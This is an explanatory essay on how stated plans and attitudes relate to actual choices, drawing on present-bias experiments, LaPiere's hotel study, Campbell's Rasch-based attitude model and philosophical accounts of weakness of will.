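The snack experiment still provides some evidence of present bias, despite the theorem. Strack and Taubinsky think it unlikely to be a coincidence that, in most studies, people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately gratifying. Taste shocks could just as easily produce the opposite pattern. If a person usually preferred fruit by 1 but had a 20 percent chance of a craving that made chocolate worth 5 more than fruit, she would order chocolate in advance and usually end up eating fruit. Present bias predicts changes only towards immediate gratification. Finding such changes repeatedly, with different goods and different people, should therefore make an observer more confident in present bias, even though no single data set rules out taste shocks.

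The size of taste shocks is also an empirical question. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found a similar gap between advance and immediate choices in two home grocery delivery programmes. They measured people's tendency to switch to less healthy food twice, and the two measurements had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and infer that stable differences between people explain 4 to 11 percent of the variation, leaving the rest to taste shocks and other new information. Squaring probably understates the stable part. If each measurement is the sum of a lasting trait and independent noise, the correlation itself is the trait's share of the variation, so the trait would explain 20 to 33 percent, and most of the variation would still come from something that doesn't last.

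Another clue is whether people want to keep their options open. The woman who might feel gorged gains 0.8 on average from the freedom to switch to chocolate, so she would refuse an offer that bound her to the fruit. About half of the grocery customers accepted such an offer. Their choice doesn't fit her case, although people who already know what they will want lose nothing by accepting, and the gym experiment showed that many people accept contracts by mistake. The customers who wanted to commit also tended to be less inconsistent.

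Time-consistent expected utility also requires the agent to forecast correctly, and the snack experiment gives some reason to doubt that people do. Among people who knew they would get their snack late in the afternoon, 44 percent of those who had just had lunch ordered fruit, compared with 22 percent of those who were hungry when they ordered. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a chocolate bar next week, so unless the hunger taught people something new about how hunger feels, their current appetite was distorting their forecast. Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, which is a different failing from present bias.

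### One set of choices and many estimates

Economists usually want to measure how present-biased people are as well as find out whether they are, and uncertainty about taste shocks is a bigger problem for measuring the degree. In some experiments, people decide in advance how to divide a tedious task between two dates, then decide again on the first date. Strack and Taubinsky use a simplified example with figures close to those of a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. In advance, the agent splits the work equally. On the first date, she does 45 percent of it on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

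If she does a share x on the first date, her costs are θ₁xᵞ then and θ₂(1 − x)ᵞ later. The exponent γ measures how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up, and θ₁ and θ₂ are taste shocks, such as being tired or busy. On the first date she chooses x to make

θ₁xᵞ + βθ₂(1 − x)ᵞ

as small as possible, using her best estimate of any shock she doesn't know yet. As before, a β below 1 means present bias. Each row of the table makes a different assumption about what she learns after making her plan, and every row fits the same choices exactly.

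| What the agent learns after planning | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both shocks, which are independent and have the same distribution | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only the later shock | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only the earlier shock | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Both shocks, where the later one is the earlier one times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The earlier shock, which affects the later one more than proportionally | 1.53 | 8.17 |
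| The earlier shock, which affects the later one less than proportionally | 0.56 | 0.15 |

*Estimates of present bias from one set of choices, after Strack and Taubinsky.*

The formulas in Strack and Taubinsky's supplement show where the differences come from. They assume that the shocks are skewed, so that a few terrible days make the work harder on average than it is on a typical day. If the agent learns only the earlier shock, the work is easier on most first dates than she allowed for, and without present bias she would usually do more than half of it then. She actually does less, so the estimated bias has to be strong. If she learns only the later shock, the work she could put off usually looks easier than she allowed for, so she has a good reason to postpone some of it, and little or no present bias is needed to explain what she does.

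A β of 8.17 would mean she cares eight times as much about later effort as about effort now. That is implausible, but her choices don't rule it out. The standard method in this literature corresponds to the first row, and its estimates are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true value. In the actual 2015 data, Strack and Taubinsky find that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 is possible if shocks simply multiply costs, even after they discard the most extreme 20 percent of individual estimates.

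### Asking how much instead of which

An observer can get much further by measuring how strongly the agent prefers one option. Strack and Taubinsky return to the snacks and suppose that the researcher asks people at both dates how much money, payable at some later time, they would give up to get the snack they prefer. A week ahead, a woman would give up $1 to have fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, she would give up $1 for the chocolate with probability 0.8 and $5 for the fruit with probability 0.2. On average she then values the fruit at

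0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20

more than the chocolate. A consistent person would have given the same figure, 20 cents, a week earlier. This woman said $1, so new information can't account for the difference. If the researcher had recorded only her choices, she would have looked exactly like the consistent woman in the first example, since both order fruit and usually eat chocolate.

This method works only if the value of the later payment does not depend on how hungry she is or on anything else she learns between the two dates. She must also value the snack and the money separately, and the observer must know how her utility depends on the amount of money. For small sums, it is reasonable to treat utility as proportional to money. Work that is a year away could be used instead of money, because people rarely learn anything in a week that changes how unpleasant they expect it to be. Large sums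 paid soon would be unsuitable, because someone who unexpectedly runs short of cash will value them more.

Augenblick and Rabin used this approach in an experiment published in 2019, in which they asked people how much work they would do for different amounts of money. Because the payment comes later, a person with a β of 0.8 who would ask for $10 to do a task next week asks for an average of $12.50 to do it today. The gym researchers relied on similar assumptions when they compared what members would pay for an incentive with what those members expected to earn from it.

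Asking the same question would distinguish the students who stayed up to watch an episode. The present-biased student valued the episode at 5 and the next day's tiredness at −8, with a β of 0.5. In the morning, she would give up as much as 3 units of a later reward to make sure she went to bed. By eleven at night, she would ask for at least 2 units to go to bed. The student without present bias would ask for 1 unit at both times. A student with taste shocks might ask for a lot on some nights and nothing on others, but her nightly average would match the figure she gave in the morning.

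### Plans for bedtime

Without such prices, an observer of bedtimes faces the same problem as the snack researchers. Suppose a woman plans every morning to be in bed by eleven but does so only on some nights. By Theorem 1, her behavior does not refute time consistency, because there are always utilities that make her plan sensible in the morning and each late night sensible when it comes.

The formula for v shows how extreme those utilities have to be. If a woman is late on 54 percent of nights, like the students in the Kok study, and prefers the episode by 1 unit on those nights, her plan makes sense as long as she prefers sleep by more than 0.54/0.46, or about 1.2 units, on the others, which is easy to believe. If she is late nine nights in ten, she must prefer sleep by more than 9 units on the tenth, and if she keeps her plan once a month, by more than 29 units on that night. An exam or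 an early flight the next morning could make sleep worth that much, but she would usually know about it in advance and would have no reason to plan an early night on the other days. A very poor record therefore makes consistency less plausible but never rules it out. Even fourteen late nights in a row would not establish that she never keeps her plan, since someone with a 5 percent chance of keeping it each night has an almost even chance of being late on all fourteen.

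Asking people to predict their behavior is more informative here than observing them for more nights. A consistent woman who plans to sleep may know she will probably stay up, just as the woman who orders fruit knows she will probably eat chocolate. If someone pays her for accuracy, her predictions should be right on average. The students in Avery and colleagues' study overestimated their sleep by more than half an hour. Unless something unforeseen kept most of them up, they don't fit the consistent model, though the cause may be optimism rather than present bias.

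All of this assumes that the observer knows what the person planned. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* that a plan nobody carries out does not appear in ordinary records of behaviour. A wristband can record when a student fell asleep, but the observer has to ask her when she meant to. Even an observer who would prefer to rely on choices alone therefore needs her statement as part of the evidence for any inconsistency.

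### Waiting for the later date

In many experiments on present bias, people make all their choices on a single day. Researchers ask someone whether she wants $100 now or $105 in a week, and whether she wants $100 in four weeks or $105 in five. If she takes the $100 in the first case and waits for the $105 in the second, she looks present-biased, but she hasn't abandoned any plan, because the two questions are about different payments.

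Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Stationarity*: on any given day, the person's ranking of two payments stays the same if both move equally far into the future.
- *Time invariance*: her ranking depends on how far away the payments are from the day she is asked, whatever the calendar date.
- *Time consistency*: her ranking of two payments with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

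Any two of stationarity, time invariance and consistency imply the third. For example, if a person with stationary preferences prefers $100 now to $105 in a week, she also prefers $100 in four weeks to $105 in five. If her preferences are also time-invariant, she will still prefer the immediate $100 when the four weeks have passed, so she sticks to her plan. An experimenter who infers inconsistency from one day's answers is therefore assuming time invariance. That assumption often fails for sleep. A student on holiday may prefer watching an episode tonight to going to bed early, but prefer an early night on a certain date in exam term. If she then goes to bed early on that date, she is consistent even though her preferences are not stationary.

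Halevy tested the properties separately with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. He found the smallest delayed payment each student would accept instead of $100, first when the $100 was available immediately and then when it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, when the $100 in the second choice had become immediate, he asked about that choice again. The 117 students in his main analysis fell into five groups.

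| Properties that the student's choices satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

By this count, 56 students, or 48 percent, were time-consistent. The share rises to almost 60 percent if one-dollar differences are ignored. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences, so an experiment on one day would have missed their inconsistency. Only 12 students were time-invariant but not stationary, as the standard account of present bias describes, and 3 of those 12 were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones. A second experiment with 59 students, who didn't know in advance that they would face the same choices again, gave similar results.

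Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became more impatient when the payments came closer. That share is not significantly different from half, so the group did not clearly lean towards the present. Halevy suggests that some of them were short of cash. Of the 25 students who took the immediate $100 every time on at least one of the two occasions, only 4 had time-invariant preferences.

A student who unexpectedly runs out of money has had a taste shock, and Strack and Taubinsky would not call her inconsistent for changing her mind. Halevy's definition would count that change as inconsistent, so his 61 inconsistent students include an unknown number who changed their minds only because they learned something in the intervening month.

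## Hotels that refused Chinese guests by letter and served them in person

The snack and payment experiments compared two choices between the same options. But a statement and an action usually differ in difficulty, because saying something is easier than doing it. Social psychologists have argued about how much this matters since 1934, when the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere published a study of American hotels and restaurants.

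LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. He expected many places to turn the couple away, but only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. They could answer yes, no, or that it depended on the circumstances. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92 percent) said no, although at least 117 of those had served the couple.

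### What the letters measured

Even if the 123 establishments that never replied are all counted as willing to accept Chinese guests, 47 percent of the full 251 refused in writing, so the missing replies can't explain the result. LaPiere also wrote to hotels and restaurants he had not visited. Their answers were similar, so the visits probably didn't cause the refusals.

A more serious flaw is that LaPiere did not know who had answered his letters. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) credits this objection to Dillehay, who pointed out in 1973 that the person who replied may not have been the person who served the couple. If a clerk gave the couple a room and the hotel's owner later wrote "no", neither person acted inconsistently.

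The question in the letter was also about Chinese people in general, while the clerk met two neat, smiling people in the company of an American academic. LaPiere thought their neatness and smiles helped. But owners could have replied that their answer depended on such things, and at most ten did.

Ajzen and colleagues describe a 2012 replication by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson that used bed and breakfasts. Owners declined or ignored emails about a honeymoon booking more often from men who seemed to have a male partner than from men who seemed heterosexual, but they made no such distinction among women. When the researchers telephoned instead, every establishment accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. The calls went to different establishments from the emails, so the study didn't show any owner refusing in writing and then accepting by phone. It does suggest that people find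 it easier to refuse someone in writing.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere never meant to show the gap between attitudes and behaviour that made his study famous. By an attitude he meant a tendency to act in a certain way, so in his view hotel staff showed their true attitude when they served the Chinese guests, and the questionnaire failed to measure it. He thought questionnaires were suitable only for matters that stay symbolic, such as predicting votes from political opinions. His position is close to that of economists who infer preferences from choices alone, and it has a similar weakness. A clerk who dislikes Chinese people may serve them to avoid a scene, and his courtesy is then weak evidence of what he thinks of them.

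Later researchers compared the same people's words and actions, which removes Dillehay's objection, but many still found little connection. In 1937 Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes were almost unrelated to how much they cheated. Wicker reviewed this literature in 1969 and found correlations rarely above 0.30. He doubted that people have stable attitudes that influence both what they say and what they do.

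### One disposition and two levels of difficulty

The psychologist Donald Campbell had already suggested in 1963 how such attitudes could exist despite the gap. He treated the reply by letter and the reception at the desk as expressions of a single disposition, prejudice against Chinese people. Refusing a couple face to face is harder than refusing an abstract group by post, so a strongly prejudiced person does both, a moderately prejudiced person refuses only by letter, and an unprejudiced person does neither. Campbell called the moderately prejudiced person's pattern pseudo-inconsistency.

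On his account, a person is really inconsistent if he does the harder thing but fails to do the easier one, for example by turning Chinese guests away at the desk but welcoming them in a letter. LaPiere's data contain at most one such case, since only one establishment turned the couple away. Similarly, teachers don't call a pupil inconsistent when she answers the easy exam questions and misses the hard ones. They conclude that she knows some of the subject.

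But Campbell's explanation doesn't make the letters true. If an owner wrote that he would refuse Chinese guests but had served the couple himself, his letter was a poor guide to his behaviour. Likewise, a woman who says "I'll be in bed by eleven" and isn't has made a false prediction, even if a moderate liking for sleep explains both the prediction and the late night. Pseudo-inconsistency removes the conflict more completely when the statement is general, such as "sleep matters to me".

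### Three ways to show that sleep matters

Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig (2010), in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, turned this idea into a formula. If p is the probability that a person does something that expresses an attitude, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

where θ is the strength of her attitude and δ is the cost of the behaviour, meaning anything that makes it harder, such as effort, money or embarrassment. The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour. If θ and δ are equal, she is as likely to do it as not, and each extra unit of attitude multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for tests of ability, where θ is the pupil's ability and δ the difficulty of a question. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig regard the relationship as formal, not causal. On their view, a strong attitude towards sleep doesn't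 cause a person to go to bed early so much as consist in her readiness to do costly things for the sake of sleep.

Suppose that saying "sleep matters to me" has a difficulty of −2, setting an alarm for bedtime has a difficulty of 0, and switching off an episode halfway through has a difficulty of 2. These numbers are invented, and only the differences between them matter. A woman with an attitude of 0 says that sleep matters with probability 0.88, sets the alarm with probability 0.5, and switches off the episode with probability 0.12. She will usually say that sleep matters and usually finish the episode, with the same attitude throughout.

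| Says sleep matters | Sets the alarm | Switches off | Share of people who do the same number of things | Best estimate of attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 100% | Below any finite value |
| Yes | No | No | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 11.7% | −1.1 |
| No | No | Yes | 1.6% | −1.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 86.7% | 1.1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 11.7% | 1.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1.6% | 1.1 |
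| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | Above any finite value |

*What three behaviours imply about a person's attitude to sleep.*

The woman who says that sleep matters and does nothing about it is consistent. Her attitude is weak, and saying that sleep matters is the only expression of it that is easy enough for her. If she also sets the alarm and then ignores it, her attitude is stronger, but still too weak to make her likely to switch off. The clearest contradictions are in the two rows with a share of 1.6 percent, in which someone switches off halfway through an episode but won't say that sleep matters. That person may have been exhausted that night, or gone to bed early for some other reason, such as a flight. Someone who switches off without having set an alarm departs only slightly from the expected order, and may not need an alarm.

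The statement is the easiest of the three behaviours, so no failure to act can contradict it. Late nights can only show that the attitude behind it is weak. This is a serious limitation if a person's statement says *how much* she values something. The formula treats "sleep matters to me" and "sleep matters more to me than any television series" as two behaviours of different difficulty, and ignores what either sentence means. If a woman says the second and never switches off the television, her choices count against her claim, even if it was easy to make.

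An observer can use the formula to choose which behaviours to look for. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a woman's attitude is 2 or −2. If she says that sleep matters, the odds rise to almost 2 to 1 in favour of the stronger attitude. If she then stays up to finish the episode, they return to exactly even, because committed people often stay up and uncommitted people often say that sleep matters. If he also learns whether she set an alarm, the odds become 7.4 to 1 for the stronger attitude if she did, or 7.4 to 1 against it if she didn't. Behaviours of middling difficulty, such as setting an alarm, best separate these two kinds of people.

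### What tests of the model found

Low correlations between attitudes and actions are compatible with Campbell's idea. Suppose half of a group has an attitude of 1 and the other half an attitude of −1. If switching off the episode has a difficulty of 2, about 27 percent of the first half and 5 percent of the second will do it. The correlation between attitude and action is only 0.30, even if a researcher measures everyone's attitude perfectly. It would be higher if the researcher counted many actions, since chance and the difficulty of each one would matter less. This fits the finding of Ajzen and colleagues that general attitudes predict patterns of behaviour much better than single acts. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions* explains that researchers who use the model look at many behaviours together for this reason. Someone committed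 to protecting the environment has to recycle, cycle, give up meat and do without a car, but may skip any one of these for personal reasons. A correlation of almost zero, like Corey's, is harder to explain this way.

Campbell's account also predicts that people will fail to do what they said they would do more often than they will do what they said they wouldn't, and studies have found this pattern. In a 1965 study by Linn, female students said whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man to help improve race relations. Those who said they were unwilling later signed very few releases, but only about half of the most willing students kept their word. According to Sheeran's 2002 review of health research, people who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or attend a cancer screening rarely do so, while between 26 and 57 percent of people who intend to do these things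 don't do them. But this asymmetry is weak evidence for Campbell, because other explanations predict it too. For example, people often say they didn't act on an intention because they forgot, and forgetting can make someone miss a screening she planned to attend but won't make her attend one she didn't plan to.

*How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?* (Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel, 2023) tested more directly whether words and actions express one attitude. It used questionnaires in which 787 residents of Saxony-Anhalt, Germany, reported on 50 past behaviours, such as belonging to a carpool, and responded to 48 statements of opinion and intention about the same kinds of behaviour. After correction for measurement error, the scale made only of behaviours and the scale made only of statements had a correlation of 0.83. When the researchers divided all 98 items into two scales of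 49, each with a mixture of both kinds, the corrected correlation was 0.94.

Kaiser and his co-authors compare the two mixed scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, which measure the same temperatures in different units. The correlation of 0.83 is high for a field in which Wicker had found so little, but it leaves about 31 percent of the variation in one scale unexplained by the other, so statements and behaviours may not measure quite the same thing. The behaviours were also self-reported on a questionnaire. A person who exaggerates her concern for the environment may exaggerate her recycling too, which would raise the correlation without bringing her words any closer to her actions. LaPiere warned against this kind of evidence. If his hotel owners had described their past conduct as they described their policy, their answers would have matched each other even though the owners had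 served Chinese guests.

Other researchers have checked whether people's answers follow the order of difficulty that the model requires. *The Role of Attitude Strength in Behavioral Spillover* (2019) used 50 environmental behaviours and compared how much the answers differed from the model's predictions with how much they should differ by chance alone. A ratio of 1 means the two amounts match exactly, and all 50 behaviours had ratios below 1.18. This is a good fit, but the data were again self-reports.

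The most direct test of Campbell's explanation contradicted it. For *Explaining the Discrepancy between Intentions and Actions* (2004), Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal had 160 college students vote on whether to contribute $8 to a scholarship fund, in a hypothetical referendum and in one with real payments. Some students voted yes in the first and no in the second. Campbell's account predicts that these students would have more moderate attitudes than those who voted yes both times, but their attitudes were just as favourable. The formula includes an element of chance, but it still predicts a difference. If half of the students had an attitude of 0 and half an attitude of 2, and the two votes had difficulties of −2 and 2, about 82 percent of the students who voted yes twice would have the stronger attitude, compared with 39 percent of those who switched from yes to no.

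A defender of Campbell could reply that the researchers measured attitudes with a questionnaire, and that moderate and committed students may both agree with statements when agreeing requires no sacrifice. But Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal also found a different cause for the gap between hypothetical and real votes. The hypothetical question brought more favourable beliefs and attitudes to mind than the real one did, and the gap disappeared when they added an appeal designed to correct for this. Sheeran's reanalysis of exercise data likewise found that people who failed to act on their intentions did not have the moderate attitudes Campbell expected. Ajzen and colleagues conclude that his hypothesis remains unsettled, but that it can't explain every case.

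### Whether costs can explain away any gap

A defender of the model could say that the appeal made it harder to vote yes insincerely. This would be hard to disprove, since researchers usually estimate a behaviour's difficulty from how many people do it. If LaPiere's establishments were all equally prejudiced, the formula would make refusing the couple in person about 8 units more difficult than refusing by letter. If half of them had turned the couple away, the estimate would have been about 2.5 units. Some difference in difficulty will exactly fit any gap between what a group says and what it does, so a gap alone can't test the model.

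The model limits how words and actions can combine within a group. In a group of 100 people, for example, 90 might say that sleep matters and 20 might switch off the episode.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Say that sleep matters and switch off | 20 | 10 |
| Say it and don't switch off | 70 | 80 |
| Don't say it and switch off | 0 | 10 |
| Do neither | 10 | 0 |

*Two groups with the same gap between words and actions.*

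In group A, everyone who does the harder thing also does the easier one, as Campbell would expect. In group B, all ten people who won't say that sleep matters switch off, but only one in nine of those who do say it switches off. Under the formula, a stronger attitude makes both behaviours more likely, so people who say that sleep matters must on average be at least as likely to switch off as people who don't say it. Group B could therefore arise only through sampling error, however hard each behaviour is. If researchers kept finding groups like B, they would have to give up the idea that the statement and the action express one attitude. LaPiere could not have found this pattern, because with a single refusal he had almost no variation in behaviour to compare with the letters.

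The formula also requires that the difference in cost between two behaviours be the same for everyone. Among people who do exactly one of two things, the ratio of those who do the cheaper one to those who do the dearer one depends only on the costs, because θ cancels:

e^(θ − δ₁) / e^(θ − δ₂) = e^(δ₂ − δ₁)

With the difficulties above, people who say sleep matters but don't set an alarm should outnumber people who set an alarm but don't say sleep matters by 7.4 to 1, however strong their attitudes are. Researchers can check this by grouping people by how many *other* things they do for their sleep. If the ratio were 7 to 1 among people who do few and 1 to 1 among people who do many, no single set of difficulties would fit both groups.

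They can make the same comparison between people who differ in something other than attitude. An early bedtime is harder for evening types than for morning types. If the ratio were 7 to 1 for morning types and 20 to 1 for evening types, it would be wrong to use the same difficulty levels for both groups in the model. An observer who did so anyway would take the evening types' extra late nights as a sign that they care less about sleep.

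## The smoker who wishes to quit

Campbell treated what people say and what they do as expressions of one attitude. Many smokers don't seem to fit that description. A man who lights a cigarette while wishing he didn't want it appears to have two conflicting attitudes, and an observer has to decide which shows what he values. Philosophers have long disagreed about such cases, partly because some doubt that anyone can knowingly act against their own judgement.

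### Actions as proof of principle

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare opened *The Language of Morals* (1952) by claiming that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles is "by studying what he did". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains his argument. A judgement such as "I ought to go to bed" is meant to guide conduct, so it must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, "Let me go to bed", can answer that question, and sincerely accepting a command means obeying it if one can. So if a woman can go to bed but doesn't, she doesn't really think she ought to.

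Hare held that, as a matter of logic, a person who sincerely thinks she ought to do something will do it if she can. If a woman stays up watching television even once while saying she ought to be asleep, he allowed only two explanations. She may be psychologically unable to stop, as he thought Medea was unable to resist her passions. Or she may be using "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people would say she ought to go to bed.

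These explanations probably don't cover all the students whom Avery and colleagues paid to sleep. Some went to bed earlier for a few dollars, so they were able to. Some also risked money on a strict bedtime, which they had little reason to do if they were only repeating other people's opinions. Hare could reply that they changed their minds between morning and night, as present bias predicts. But some people seem to give in without changing their minds or losing control. J. L. Austin wrote that we often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse", and he imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there was one for each person.

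Hare thought the alternative to his view was worse. If judgements about what is best had no special connection with action, ignoring them would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up another, but it does seem odder.

### Davidson's three principles

In 1970 Donald Davidson tried to preserve that connection without denying that people are weak-willed. He called an action incontinent if a person does it intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. He then stated three principles. Applied to the sleeper, they are:

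- *P1*: If she wants to go to bed more than she wants to watch the episode, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally go to bed if she does either intentionally.
- *P2*: If she judges that it would be better to go to bed than to watch the episode, then she wants to go to bed more.
- *P3*: There are incontinent actions.

The first two principles seem to rule out the third. If she judges that going to bed is better, then by P2 she wants to do that more, and by P1 she will not intentionally watch the episode instead.

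Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear in his definition of incontinence but not in P2. He thought that people reason from judgements of the form "in light of r, a is better than b". For example, going to bed is better in light of tomorrow's meeting, but watching the episode is better in light of the cliffhanger. The sleeper can judge that all her reasons taken together favour bed without judging unconditionally that bed is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to Hercule Poirot, who may find that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. P2 applies only to unconditional judgements, so she can judge that her reasons favour bed and still stay up, and all three principles remain true.

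On this view the sleeper does not contradict herself, but she is irrational because she breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, the rule that one should do what one judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson also held that a weak-willed person makes an unconditional judgement in favour of what she does. So an observer who agreed with Davidson would take the sleeper's statement as an honest summary of her reasons, and her staying up late as evidence of her unconditional judgement.

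Michael Bratman objected with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." P1 and P2 make this impossible if Sam means what he says without qualification. Davidson would have to say that Sam hasn't yet reached an unconditional verdict, but nothing in the story suggests that he is undecided.

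The simplest way to allow for cases like Sam's is to give up P2. Alfred Mele argues that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how highly she rates it, for example when a reward is close at hand. The sleeper could then judge without reservation that going to bed is better and still want to watch the episode more. Her statement would show what she values, while her late night would show only which want was stronger. But if she can act against her judgement on a want she disapproves of, Mele must explain how she differs from someone acting under a compulsion. Incentives offer a partial answer, since a student who would go to bed for a few dollars is probably not acting under a compulsion.

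### A preference for a different preference

Richard Jeffrey described the smoker's conflict without mentioning judgement at all. The smoker in his *Preference among Preferences* (1974), as Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, summarises the case, prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. To express this, Jeffrey introduced a connective, "pref", that joins two sentences. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that it belongs to the same grammatical category as the logician's arrow for strict implication. If S is "I smoke" and A is "I abstain", then "S pref A" is also a sentence, so it can itself appear on either side of another "pref". The smoker's position is

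S pref A

(A pref S) pref (S pref A)

The two lines are consistent because the first ranks smoking against abstaining, while the second ranks two preferences he might have. He would contradict himself only if he also held A pref S.

Both lines also fit into one ordinary ranking, provided that each outcome includes what he prefers as well as what he does.

| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 1 |
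| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 2 |
| He prefers smoking, and abstains | 3 |
| He prefers abstaining, and smokes | 4 |

*One ranking that would fit Jeffrey's smoker.*

The smoker would most like to prefer abstaining and to abstain. His second choice is to prefer smoking and smoke, and his third is to prefer smoking but abstain. While he prefers smoking, only the second and third are open to him, so he smokes. He would take a pill that reversed his preference if he expected to act on the new one, because he would then get his first choice. But he would not let a friend lock up his cigarettes, because he would then get his third. A present-biased student who expects to stay up late is different, because in the morning she would accept a penalty for staying up.

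An observer could therefore make the sleeper two offers, a penalty for late nights and some way to make television less appealing to her. If she wanted only the second, she would resemble Jeffrey's smoker, and her statement would describe a preference she wishes she had rather than the one her late night reveals. The observer could not discover this just by watching her choose between bed and an episode every night, because in Ji's model a preference over preferences can't be told apart from an ordinary preference as long as the available options stay the same.

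But the smoker's wish may be more ordinary than Jeffrey's notation suggests. The top three rows of the table could be relabelled "abstaining without cravings", "smoking" and "abstaining with cravings". Under these labels, the smoker wants something he can't have, as he might want harmless cigarettes, and his wish gives an observer no reason to regard his smoking as a mistake. Jeffrey showed that the conflict can be coherent, but not which preference counts as the smoker's own.

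In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a certain desire, from a second-order volition, which is a desire for a certain desire to be the one that moves a person to act. For example, a therapist might want to feel a craving for a drug so that she can understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it. She has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When it loses, there is a "discrepancy between his will and his second-order volitions", as Frankfurt puts it in a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College.

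Frankfurt thought that being a person requires second-order volitions. He called a creature without them a wanton, which, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, doesn't care which of its desires moves it. If the sleeper wants to be moved by her desire for sleep, her statement represents her, rather than her late night. If she has no view about which desire should move her, an observer has no basis for treating either as more truly hers.

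Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a second-order volition is only another desire, so its authority must come from something else. Someone may want her desire for sleep to determine what she does only because her parents were strict about bedtimes, and she may resent that influence when she thinks about it. Her resentment is a third-order attitude, and an observer could also ask where its authority comes from.

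Amartya Sen, also writing in the 1970s, proposed ranking whole preference orders instead of single preferences or desires. Three options, such as going to bed, reading a novel and watching an episode, can be ordered in six ways without ties. The sleeper's actual order might be episode, novel, bed, while the one she considers best might be bed, novel, episode. She might consider novel, bed, episode better than her actual order but not ideal. This allows for partial improvement, which Jeffrey's two-option case leaves out. If she starts reading novels instead of watching television, an observer who knows her ranking of orders can conclude that her choices have moved closer to her values, even though she still goes to bed late.

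Sen wanted these rankings of rankings to express moral judgements, so Hare's suspicion about inverted commas applies to them too. The sleeper may be ranking the orders by a standard she thinks other people expect her to meet. She is also unlikely to have ranked every possible order. Ten options can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so an observer could hope to learn only a few of her comparisons.

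### Huckleberry Finn's better action

Frankfurt's theory suggests that when a person's words and actions conflict, observers should trust what she says on reflection. One of Davidson's examples casts doubt on this rule. A man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that it would be better to stay there, since skipping one night won't do much harm and getting up might spoil his sleep. Then he gets up and brushes them anyway. His action is weak-willed but also dutiful, and he may well care more about his teeth than his reasoning suggested.

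In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, because Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. When he has the chance, he lies to protect Jim instead, and blames himself afterwards. An observer who trusted Huck's considered statement would conclude that he values Miss Watson's property rights more than Jim's freedom. Considering what kind of person Huck wishes to be would not help, because a boy who thinks he has done wrong may also wish he were the kind of boy who does right.

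In 1974, Jonathan Bennett saw the case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and he thought people should sometimes let their sympathies correct their principles. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who let an evil morality override his sympathies. On Bennett's reading, Huck's action expresses a good feeling, but his moral principles remain the ones he states.

Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks he responds to a real reason to help Jim, which is that Jim is a person like himself, without recognising it as one. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," she wrote in 2000 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Her own example is Emily, who has always believed that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. If she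 quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement, but quitting fits far more of her other beliefs and desires than staying would.

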